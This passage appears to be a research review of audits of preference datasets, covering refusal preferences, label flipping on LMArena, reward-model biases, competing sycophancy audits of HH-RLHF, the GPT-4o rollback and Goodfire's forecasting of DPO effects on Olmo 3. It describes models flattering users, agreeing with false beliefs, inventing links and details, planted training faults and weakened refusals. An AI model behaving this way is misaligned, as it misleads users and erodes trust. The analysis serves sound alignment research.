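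Users' dislike of refusals is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a safe model. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one response had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. Users nearly always chose the one that complied. LMArena users also preferred responses with sexual content, even after the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. Users may partly be reacting to how the model refuses. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

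Annotators for HH-RLHF instead favoured refusing violent or illegal requests. Developers often combine preference datasets, and a mixture of these two would give opposite signals about refusal, which would not necessarily cancel. By the same rough calculation, HH-RLHF's mean difference in favour of refusing is only about 0.013, so training on equal numbers of pairs from each would probably penalize refusals at first. A model could in principle learn both preferences if the two datasets contained different kinds of request, but where the requests are alike, the labels conflict.

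Besides refusal, the datasets also conflict on humor and tone. Movva and colleagues used an LLM judge to check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same properties. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but was the most heavily penalized property on PRISM.

How the response pairs were built also affected what the audit could find. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses were deliberately varied and differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

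An average can also hide disagreement among annotators. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer prose to lists, although the dataset as a whole penalizes prose more than any other property. They then let the weight on this feature vary by annotator. Using up to 16 conversations from each person to set that weight improved predictions of the person's other choices by as much as 1.1% in AUC.

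### A topic that lost because it was irrelevant

Emphasizing sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment. The response pairs suggest that annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice rather than expressing a political preference, and 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. One user asked for help building a first website, and the rejected response began by urging them to consider its environmental impact and find a host that runs on renewable energy. Another wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event and got advice about renting or thrift shopping. The dataset's recipe included an instruction to express diverse values, and the model followed it even when those values didn't fit the question.

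Irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty, because its size also varied with annotators' politics and country. In either case, a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask how to reduce their emissions. Movva and colleagues raise this risk but did not test for it. Developers could check by scoring responses to prompts about the environment, or reduce the risk by adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the better response discusses it.

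### Flipping 1,000 labels

Because every pair has a value for every feature, an auditor can trace a finding to particular pairs and change them. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

With the original labels, the reward model scored 8.9% on the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. It had learned to prefer the unsafe responses. After the flips it scored 46.2%, still getting more than half of the questions wrong, and its accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, showed no clear change. The researchers had started from two LMArena releases with about 240,000 votes in total, so flipping a small part of the data had a large effect. They did not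 train a language model on the reward model's scores.

LMArena's votes also determine a public ranking of models, so the researchers recalculated the ranking with the same 1,000 labels flipped. The site uses Elo scores, in which a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the time. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high rankings tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often. Flipping a label affects the scores more than deleting the pair would, because it turns the refusing model's loss into a win. The new ranking assumes that a correct refusal deserves to win, so it no longer measures only which responses users liked.

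### What the named features leave out

Movva and colleagues removed conversations that weren't in English. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because the labels for those prompts may depend on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. The chat-template marker in the Skywork data was mostly in mathematics and code, so the second filter would have discarded most of the affected pairs before the audit began.

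Rare properties are also hard to find. With 32 features and about four active per pair, the average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs. A few named features are active in only 1% to 3% of pairs, but a property that rare has to compete with much more common differences for one of the 32 features. Using more features helps somewhat. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 128 features produced 72 distinct named properties, compared with 24 for the standard size. However, the larger autoencoders did not predict the labels any better across the seven datasets.

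Some of what determines a choice may be hard to name. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied the same 32-feature method to the choices of three LLM judges on 27,734 pairs. They could name 18 of the features, which predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. They then trained a neural network to predict the choices and extracted 32 features from inside it. Those features reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six had a name that passed the test. An auditor who reports only named features may therefore leave out much of what determines the labels.

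The named features still showed how the judges differed from people. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each about six points less favourable than people towards responses that fulfilled harmful requests. All three judges preferred concrete, measurable advice to advice that embraced uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. Developers who replace human labels with a judge's would change both preferences in the dataset.

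Asking a language model for likely reasons covers even less of the variation between responses. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a model give reasons for choosing either response in a pair, without showing it which one people had chosen. They condensed the reasons into 15 properties, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. These accounted for 6% of the variation in the embedding differences between responses, compared with about 15% for films and 17% for wines using the same approach. Much of the remaining 94% may be irrelevant to people's choices, but training can still reinforce any part of it that happens to separate chosen from rejected responses.

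### Testing a proposed property by rewriting

All the properties found so far correlate with the labels. An auditor can test whether a property itself earns a higher score by rewriting responses to change that property, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for five properties they already suspected.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, build this test into the search. A language model reads sampled responses with their reward scores and proposes properties that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove each property while changing as little else as possible. For a property A, the researchers then calculate

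R(A) = mean of ( reward with A − reward without A ),

J(A) = share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half.

A property counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model rewards it but the judge does not prefer it. A language model writes variations on the most promising candidates, and the cycle repeats. The audit then tests the remaining candidates on new prompts and with three different rewriting models, which makes it less likely that the way one model rewrites text explains the result.

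The researchers ran the search on 20 topics with Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on RewardBench 2. It produced 17 candidates, 10 of which passed a final test on unseen prompts. One was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about political events and figures. The search found it by accident, after a typo in a sampled response led it to try spelling mistakes as a property. The reward model penalized spelling mistakes, and it penalized the next variation, repeated words, even more. But it rewarded extra spacing, which led the search to triple spaces. An auditor would be unlikely to think of this property, and a method that looks only for common differences between natural responses would probably miss it too. The result does not show where the preference came from, because the search examined the reward model and not the pairs used to train it.

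*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a similar filter, keeping a proposed explanation only if it passes a test on altered responses. Using 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it identified six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

Even after a rewriting test, a property may be described too narrowly. Wang and colleagues' search found that the Skywork model gave higher rewards to responses with a brief quotation from a named official when the question was about an event that never happened. The researchers suspected that the model rewarded invented detail in general, so they wrote that property themselves and tested it. Adding specific, false details about the fictitious event raised the reward by an average of 2.52, while the judge preferred the version with these details only 15.6% of the time.

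## Why do two audits of the same pairs disagree?

Two research teams have audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, for sycophancy, which is agreement with the user at the expense of truth. One concluded that the dataset rewards matching the user's beliefs, while the other concluded that its preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. Much of the conflict arises because the teams counted different things as agreement. Similarly, a dispute over whether UltraFeedback's labels favour helpfulness over safety depends on the choice of scorer.

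### Agreement as a predictor of choice

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, polite or entertaining, and could call a tie. A logistic regression, like the earlier one for lists and length, estimated a weight for each feature. It was Bayesian and assumed at the start that every weight was close to zero, so only features with good support in the data got sizeable weights.

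The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although authoritativeness was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

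For the belief feature, GPT-4 was instructed to choose the response that agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated or implied. It was not asked to check whether the user was right. A response can therefore score well on this feature by suggesting lentil stew to a vegetarian or by agreeing with a parent who fears that vaccines cause autism.

Truthfulness was a separate feature, so the weight on agreement describes pairs whose responses are equally truthful. A sycophantic response agrees more but is less truthful, so its predicted effect depends on both weights. Suppose agreement alone raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and truthfulness alone raises it to 54%. The sycophantic response would win about 52% of the time. If the two figures were swapped, it would win about 48%. A large weight on agreement is therefore not enough to show that the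 dataset rewards sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

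This test shows that people and reward models sometimes reward agreement with a false belief. It was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. We can't infer from it how often such a choice arises in HH-RLHF, where few replies are likely to be so carefully selected.

### Agreement when the user is wrong

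*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) includes the user's correctness in its definition of inappropriate agreement. An LLM judge first classifies each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other categories, then rates the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and as inappropriate pushback if it challenges a valid claim.

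They applied the judge to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, keeping only conversations in which the user made a claim. Their main statistic is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. This gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, making up 39.6%, 51.8% and 69.8% of pairs.

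Like the mean difference, this gap mixes frequency with consistency, but the published shares are enough to separate the two:

| Dataset | Pairs that differ in agreeableness | More agreeable response won | Pairs with inappropriate agreement in only one response | That response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.4% | 58.8% | 15.2% | 57.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 48.2% | 58.9% | 19.7% | 55.3% |
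| Community Alignment | 30.1% | 52.5% | 13.1% | 50.4% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that the gap for inappropriate agreement is even smaller, about 2 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In HH-RLHF, though, that gap is small mainly because fewer pairs differ in inappropriate agreement. In the pairs that do differ, inappropriate agreement wins almost as often as agreement in general. A 58% win rate may also still be harmful. In Singhal and colleagues' study of length, the longer response won only 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, but the reward model still came to rely heavily on length.

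People also disliked unwarranted pushback. When only one response in a Chatbot Arena pair challenged a valid claim, that response won 26% of the time. The gap of −4.1 points is about twice the size of the one for inappropriate agreement. Penalizing such responses is sensible, but a model that cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn to challenge users less overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly worry that a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general.

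Their argument that the preference is often appropriate rests on splitting the pairs by type of claim. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
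| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF fits their description fairly well, but the largest gap in the table is in Chatbot Arena, for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate. Some of these figures may be imprecise, since the researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the standard error would be about 7 points.

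Community Alignment's small average gap also hides differences between types of claim. Among its annotators in the United States, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims about the user's character or abilities. Averaging over every subject would similarly hide the problem if a dataset rewarded sycophancy in only one subject, such as physics.

The two audits are compatible on HH-RLHF. Both found that people chose the more agreeable response somewhat more often, and neither found that people valued agreement above everything else. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena modestly reward agreement, including some that is inappropriate, but Community Alignment shows almost no overall preference for it, so the claim that human feedback in general rewards flattery is too broad. It is less clear whether people chose the more agreeable responses because of the agreement.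 Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not hold length or other properties fixed, while Sharma and colleagues controlled for 22 other features but not for whether the user was right.

### Other definitions of sycophancy

Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check a response against, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", or desired self-image. A response can protect face by validating the user's feelings, giving only indirect advice, accepting the user's framing, or siding with the user in a moral conflict regardless of which side they take.

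In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a married woman with a baby asks how to be more confident when making friends. A model begins by telling her that her feelings are completely normal, which they count as validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge would probably not count this reply, because it counts supportive language only when the response endorses a claim that needs correcting. Cheng and colleagues say that validation may be helpful here. They measure how often models affirm users without taking a position on the right amount.

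One study found higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred responses across four preference datasets, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary of it describes the differences as small. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a related study by Cheng and co-workers, found that users preferred and trusted sycophantic advice about personal conflicts in their own lives. Crowdworkers comparing replies to a stranger's misconception have less reason to enjoy agreement, so the two groups could label the same responses differently.

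Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy from models' internal activations instead. They gave models a user's biography and opinion followed by a two-option question, and compared the activations for the answer that matched the user's opinion with those for the other answer. They used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction" to score training data. In the preference data for all three model families they studied, chosen responses scored higher on average than rejected ones.

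These scores may measure more than sycophancy. For Tülu 3, the highest-scoring dataset contained mathematics problems written around fictional people. In a typical example, the response adds up what Mr. Johnson will spend on taking his three children to the pool. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring data tended to include named people and cheerful words. Adding the direction to a model's activations made Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 much more sycophantic but had little effect on Olmo 3, and a direction that changes a model's behaviour can still be a poor label for text.

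The same study found evidence against preference training being the main source of sycophancy. Across three benchmarks and three model families, models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their later scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. However, the size of the effect depends on the test. Blank and colleagues used a different test of user pushback and saw Olmo 3's rate more than double during DPO. Sharma and colleagues had not attributed sycophancy to preferences alone either. They saw it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning and concluded that earlier training probably contributed.

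### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a follow-up, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this added reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

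This is evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed model. It is weaker evidence about preference datasets, because a thumbs-up rates one response and does not compare two. OpenAI also made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial alone, so its account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI did not specifically track sycophancy in its tests before release, and it launched the model even though some expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off.

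### A definition inside the judge's instructions

When a language model labels the responses, its instructions also define what counts as good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write scoring instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded responses that validate the user's views, and those for "social harmony" rewarded responses that avoid correcting the user, even on factual errors.

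The researchers then trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using one set of instructions per run. For each of 20 values, one run rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. Models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and models rewarded for the opposites did so 36.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

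An auditor who checked a dataset using the "supportiveness" instructions would count some sycophantic responses as successes. Even instructions with the same meaning can lead to different labels. For example, Lyu and Rahmani's judge reversed 93 of the labels that their written rules had produced.

### One verdict for UltraFeedback

GPT-4 rated four aspects of every UltraFeedback response, but the version used for DPO keeps only one overall preference for each pair. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests whether that preference reflects quality in general or one particular view of it. The researchers re-scored 500 random pairs in three ways and counted how often the preferred response got the higher score.

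| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's separate score for safety | 45.2% |

According to the paper, this suggests that the labels trade safety for helpfulness. The safety score clearly ranks the pairs differently from the two general scores. If the safety score were unrelated to the labels, the two would agree on about 50% of pairs, and a result at least this far from 50% would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%, and three more agreements among the 500 pairs would have raised the p-value above the usual 5% threshold.

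Even a firm result below 50% would not show that the chosen responses were less safe. The safety score was learned from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-labeled responses to mostly harmful questions. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), UltraFeedback's prompts instead come from sources such as UltraChat, ShareGPT and TruthfulQA, which cover ordinary conversation, general instructions and factual questions. For a request to summarize an article, both responses are usually safe, and a small difference in their safety scores may reflect length or tone.

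Suppose safety matters in 10% of the pairs, and the safety score agrees with the labels in half of the others. To reach 45.2% overall, it would have to agree in only 2% of the pairs where safety matters, which seems implausibly low. Another possible explanation is a slight bias across ordinary pairs. If the safety score were always higher for the shorter response, and the longer response won 55% of the time, agreement would be about 45% without any conflict over safety.

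The general scorers are not fully independent checks either. Skywork's model was trained without UltraFeedback, but ArmoRM was trained partly on UltraFeedback's own ratings, so we should expect it to reproduce some of the same judgments. ArmoRM's general and safety scores also come from the same network. Skywork's 73.0% is therefore the strongest evidence that the labels capture a widely shared idea of quality, though it could partly be because both the labels and Skywork's model favor longer or better-formatted responses.

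Reducing GPT-4's ratings to one verdict discards information, and Argilla's relabelling showed how much the verdict depends on the rule used to combine them. But none of the four ratings was for safety, so keeping them separate would not have revealed a conflict between helpfulness and safety. Finding one would require new labels for the pairs in which safety matters. If those were 5% of the dataset, a random sample of 500 would contain about 25, and the standard error of the agreement rate among them would be 10 percentage points. An auditor would do better to pick out the safety-relevant prompts first and then sample from them.

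### Checking the definition and the grader

Both disputes would be easier to resolve if the auditors had agreed on how to treat difficult cases before scoring anything. A definition of sycophancy has to specify whether comforting someone or following a stated preference counts, and what to do when a message contains one true claim and one false one. Worked examples help with this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected 126 cases with expert labels, gave 27 to their judge as examples and used the other 99 to test it. The judge's decision on inappropriate agreement matched the experts' in 92.9% of the test cases.

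Repeating an audit with a different grader shows how much the result depends on the grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated theirs with two other models. All three graders found chosen responses more agreeable on average in every dataset, so that conclusion is fairly robust. But any two graders agreed on which response in a pair was more agreeable, or that the two tied, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The researchers report results by type of claim only for the original grader, so the figures for valid and invalid claims are less secure than the overall gaps.

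Graders from the same family may share mistakes, and two of these three were Gemini models. Reward models built on the same language model may also share mistakes, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Using graders with different base models and training data makes it less likely that their agreement comes from a shared bias.

Agreement between graders still doesn't show that they are right, so people need to label a sample too. In a separate test on 299 responses, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. That figure may be too optimistic for the preference datasets. Two graders that are each 92% accurate on a yes-or-no question agree at least 84% of the time, even if they never make the same mistake. On the responses from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two of the three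 graders gave the same answer about inappropriate agreement only 71% to 78% of the time, so at least two of the three must have been less than 92% accurate there.

In all 24 of its mistakes on the 299 responses, the judge reported inappropriate agreement where most of the people saw none. If such false positives are equally common among chosen and rejected responses without inappropriate agreement, they only shrink the measured gap. But suppose two-thirds of responses contain no inappropriate agreement, and the judge wrongly flags 16% of those among the chosen responses and 13% among the rejected ones, perhaps because the chosen ones are warmer. That difference alone would create a 2-point gap, as large as the one reported for Chatbot Arena. To rule this out, an auditor would need people to label chosen and rejected responses from the dataset itself, without knowing which were which, and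 would then compare the judge's error rates for the two groups.

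## Can an audit predict what a model will learn?

An audit describes a dataset, but developers mostly want to know what a model will do after training on it. To test whether an audit can predict this, researchers have to derive the expected changes from the preference pairs alone, train the model, and compare its actual changes with the expected ones. The mean difference between chosen and rejected responses is one rough forecast.

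Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, made this comparison for Dolci, the collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) forecast the dataset's effects and checked the forecasts against models trained on it.

### Reading the pairs through the model

Unlike Movva and colleagues, who applied a sparse autoencoder to embeddings from a separate model, Bhalla and colleagues applied one to the model they were about to train. This was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet gone through DPO. At each token of a response, the autoencoder represents the model's internal activations with about 128 of some 65,000 features. Bhalla and colleagues reasoned that preference training mostly strengthens or weakens concepts the model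 already has, so a forecast should be stated in terms of those concepts.

A single feature can be very narrow, so the researchers sorted features that tend to fire on the same texts into 814 groups and had GPT-5-mini describe the groups. They then searched for preferences in two ways. The first search starts from the features of the responses.

1. It sorts the pairs into 512 clusters by which features appear in either response, ignoring the labels.
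2. For each pair, a feature scores 1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one. It scores −1 in the reverse case and 0 otherwise.
3. It averages these scores over each group of features. If a group has ten features, of which four score 1, one scores −1 and five score 0, the pair's score for the group is 0.3.
4. It compares the average score inside a cluster with the average in the rest of the dataset.
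5. It drops any result that has opposite signs in two halves of the data.

The second step counts discordant pairs, as in the refusal audit, but for thousands of features at once. The first step ignores the labels so that the search isn't circular. Two pairs about graphic violence go in the same cluster even if a refusal won in one and lost in the other, so the search can then measure which outcome won more often.

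The fourth step removes preferences found across the whole dataset, such as those that arise because chosen responses are longer. This makes unusual clusters easier to find, but a preference of equal strength in every cluster would score zero, even though training would reinforce it. An auditor therefore also needs the overall averages.

The second search starts from the prompts. It groups features that fire on the same prompts and, separately, groups features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together. For each prompt group, it tests whether the chosen and rejected responses differ unusually on the prompts that express the group most strongly. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

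### What the R² of 0.9 compares

Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO and ran the autoencoder on both sets. For each feature group, they compared the chosen-minus-rejected difference in the dataset, which was the forecast, with the change in the model's responses after training. Across the groups, the two agreed with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

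The second search makes a separate forecast for each combination of a prompt group and a response group, and its R² was 0.58. The researchers think this is lower because many prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, presents 0.9 as the accuracy with which the company can predict the behaviours that DPO will amplify or suppress. The figure comes from a narrower test, which compared feature activations on Dolci prompts in one 8-billion-parameter model. It does not mean that nine out of ten predicted behaviours appeared.

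R² also gives the most weight to the groups that change most. Suppose that 20 of the 814 groups change by one unit and the other 794 change by 0.05 units, with half of each set going up and half going down. A forecast that gets the 20 right and predicts no change for the rest has an R² of 0.91, even though it misses 794 changes. Formatting and other common properties may account for much of the actual R², and an auditor could count many of those without a sparse autoencoder.

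### What changed after training on Dolci

The researchers also tested behaviour directly. The first search had found clusters in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. According to Goodfire, many of the prompts in these clusters put the request inside a story or hypothetical case. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests more often, as expected from the search.

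Ai2 (2026), the institute that created Dolci and Olmo, describes the same experiments and says Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to such pairs. It adds that this was possible because the individual pairs, intermediate models and training recipes are public. Ai2's account is useful confirmation because Ai2 knows the dataset best, but Ai2 did not repeat the experiments. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. According to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, the company is building the method into Silico, a product that includes a research agent priced at $1,000 a month.

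The second search found four narrower behaviours, and the researchers tested each with 100 prompts. The last column shows the best result from their attempts to prevent the change.

| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Best attempt to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from a description without its name | Share of prompts | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | Links that did not work | 37 | 412 | 354 |
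| Praising users for nonsensical physics questions | Judge's score, 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Writing an odd genre of fan fiction | Judge's score, 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The fan-fiction prompts ask for a scene in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish with the smell. In the Dolci pairs, the chosen response contains the scene and the rejected one is a refusal. Few developers would think to test how a model responds to such requests.

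The invented links are a more practical problem. When prompts asked for resources on subjects such as stigma, the chosen responses often contained web addresses, and the model learned to give many more addresses but not to give real ones. The measure is rough because a link checker can fail to reach a real page, but such errors are unlikely to explain an elevenfold increase.

DPO hardly changed the model's scores on a general set of sycophancy tests, which were already high. The increase appeared only with pseudo-profound physics prompts full of fake equations. But the judge scored how much the response praised the user's question, not whether it accepted a false claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition of inappropriate agreement would exclude some of this praise. The examples Bhalla and colleagues print from Dolci are sincere questions, such as what a photon is. The chosen responses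 open by telling users that they are thinking deeply or are right to be frustrated.

These tests show that the search can find real changes that standard tests miss. But because the researchers picked some of the most striking results to report, we can't tell from them how often the search's warnings are false alarms.

### Four ways to block a preference

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop models from learning unwanted behaviours. All four rely on the idea that a model learns a behaviour less strongly if something else already explains why it appears in the chosen responses.

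- Data filtering removes the pairs, or the words within them, that show the behaviour.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the behaviour. The model can then attribute the behaviour to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
- Activation steering pushes the model's internal activations towards the behaviour during training, so the weights do not have to change to produce it.
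- Reward shaping adds a term to the DPO loss.

Reward shaping is the easiest to follow in the mathematics. Let m be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, and let s(y) measure how strongly response y shows the behaviour. The new loss on a pair is

− log σ( m + λ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ) ),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training, m is 0. Suppose the chosen response shows the behaviour, the rejected one does not, and the added term comes to 2. The loss then treats the pair as if the model already ranked it correctly with 88% confidence, and the factor that scales the pair's effect on the weights drops from 0.5 to 0.12. In a pair with the opposite preference, the added term is −2 and the factor rises to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore do more than cancel a preference in the data. With a large enough λ, it can reverse it.

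The researchers tested the four methods on a fault they had planted in the training data. They rewrote about 5% of the examples used for instruction training and replaced the responses in about 5% of the Dolci pairs, so that the chosen response kept mentioning goblins and the rejected one did not. Goblins then appeared in about half of the trained model's responses to unrelated test questions. All four methods greatly reduced the mentions. They also worked on four other planted traits, including cheerfulness and overconfidence, although removing individual words was less effective for traits spread across a whole response.

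The goblin test is good evidence that the methods can block a known behaviour, but weaker evidence that the audit can discover an unknown one. Goodfire says its pipeline identified the goblins, but in the experiment the paper describes, the researchers already knew about the trait and built a detector for it from examples written for that purpose.

### Where the fixes worked and where they failed

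The weakened refusals are a more realistic test. Each cell of this table gives the average rate of harmful responses, then the share of benign requests that the model answered. Tülu 3 trained on its own preference pairs, and the other models trained on Dolci.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO without 5% of the pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
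| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Ordinary DPO made every model more likely to answer benign requests, but also harmful ones. The filter dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. Removing these pairs brought harmful responses down to or below their pre-DPO level in all four models and kept most of the improvement on benign requests.

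Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which reduced harmful responses further. But with reward shaping, three of the four models also answered fewer benign requests than they had before DPO, so a developer who wants to avoid needless refusals might reasonably choose the filter. Both methods kept general accuracy within about a percentage point of ordinary DPO. For the two smaller models, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best, which somewhat inflates the results. For the two larger models, they used a single setting for each of these two methods.

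The other two methods did worse. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from this experiment. Steering the chosen responses lowered Tülu 3's rate of harmful responses only from 19.7% to 17.9%, and it weakened the internal direction that normally makes a model refuse. The researchers suspect that the model learned to work around the steering. The rate fell to 8.8% when they steered the rejected responses instead.

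In a test on formatting, researchers tried to suppress one of five habits at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables. Most methods also suppressed the other four, because their detectors responded to formatting in general. Detectors built from single autoencoder features were more precise but removed less of the formatting, perhaps because the autoencoder splits a habit like bold text across several features.

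The attempts to prevent the four narrow behaviours mostly failed. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was small. A filter for web addresses in the chosen response removed 9,732 pairs, but broken links fell only from 412 to 354, which undid about 15% of the increase caused by DPO. Unless the filter missed many addresses, most of the increase must have come from pairs without links in the chosen response, perhaps through a broader preference for detailed, authoritative-looking answers. The search correctly predicted the change, but the pairs it identified were not the main cause.

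The fan fiction followed a similar pattern. Training without the cluster of prompts, about 0.3% of Dolci, produced a slightly higher score than ordinary DPO. The researchers found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the instruction-training data. The model may already have learned the genre there, and other Dolci pairs could then have made it more willing to write such stories.

### Forecasting a change in values

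Other researchers tried to predict more broadly how training changes a model's ranking of 265 values. They used nearly 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other, had an LLM judge rate which value each response favoured, and turned the ratings into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. In Olmo 3 7B, instruction training raised safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness, and DPO lowered them again. This supports the Goodfire finding with a different test.

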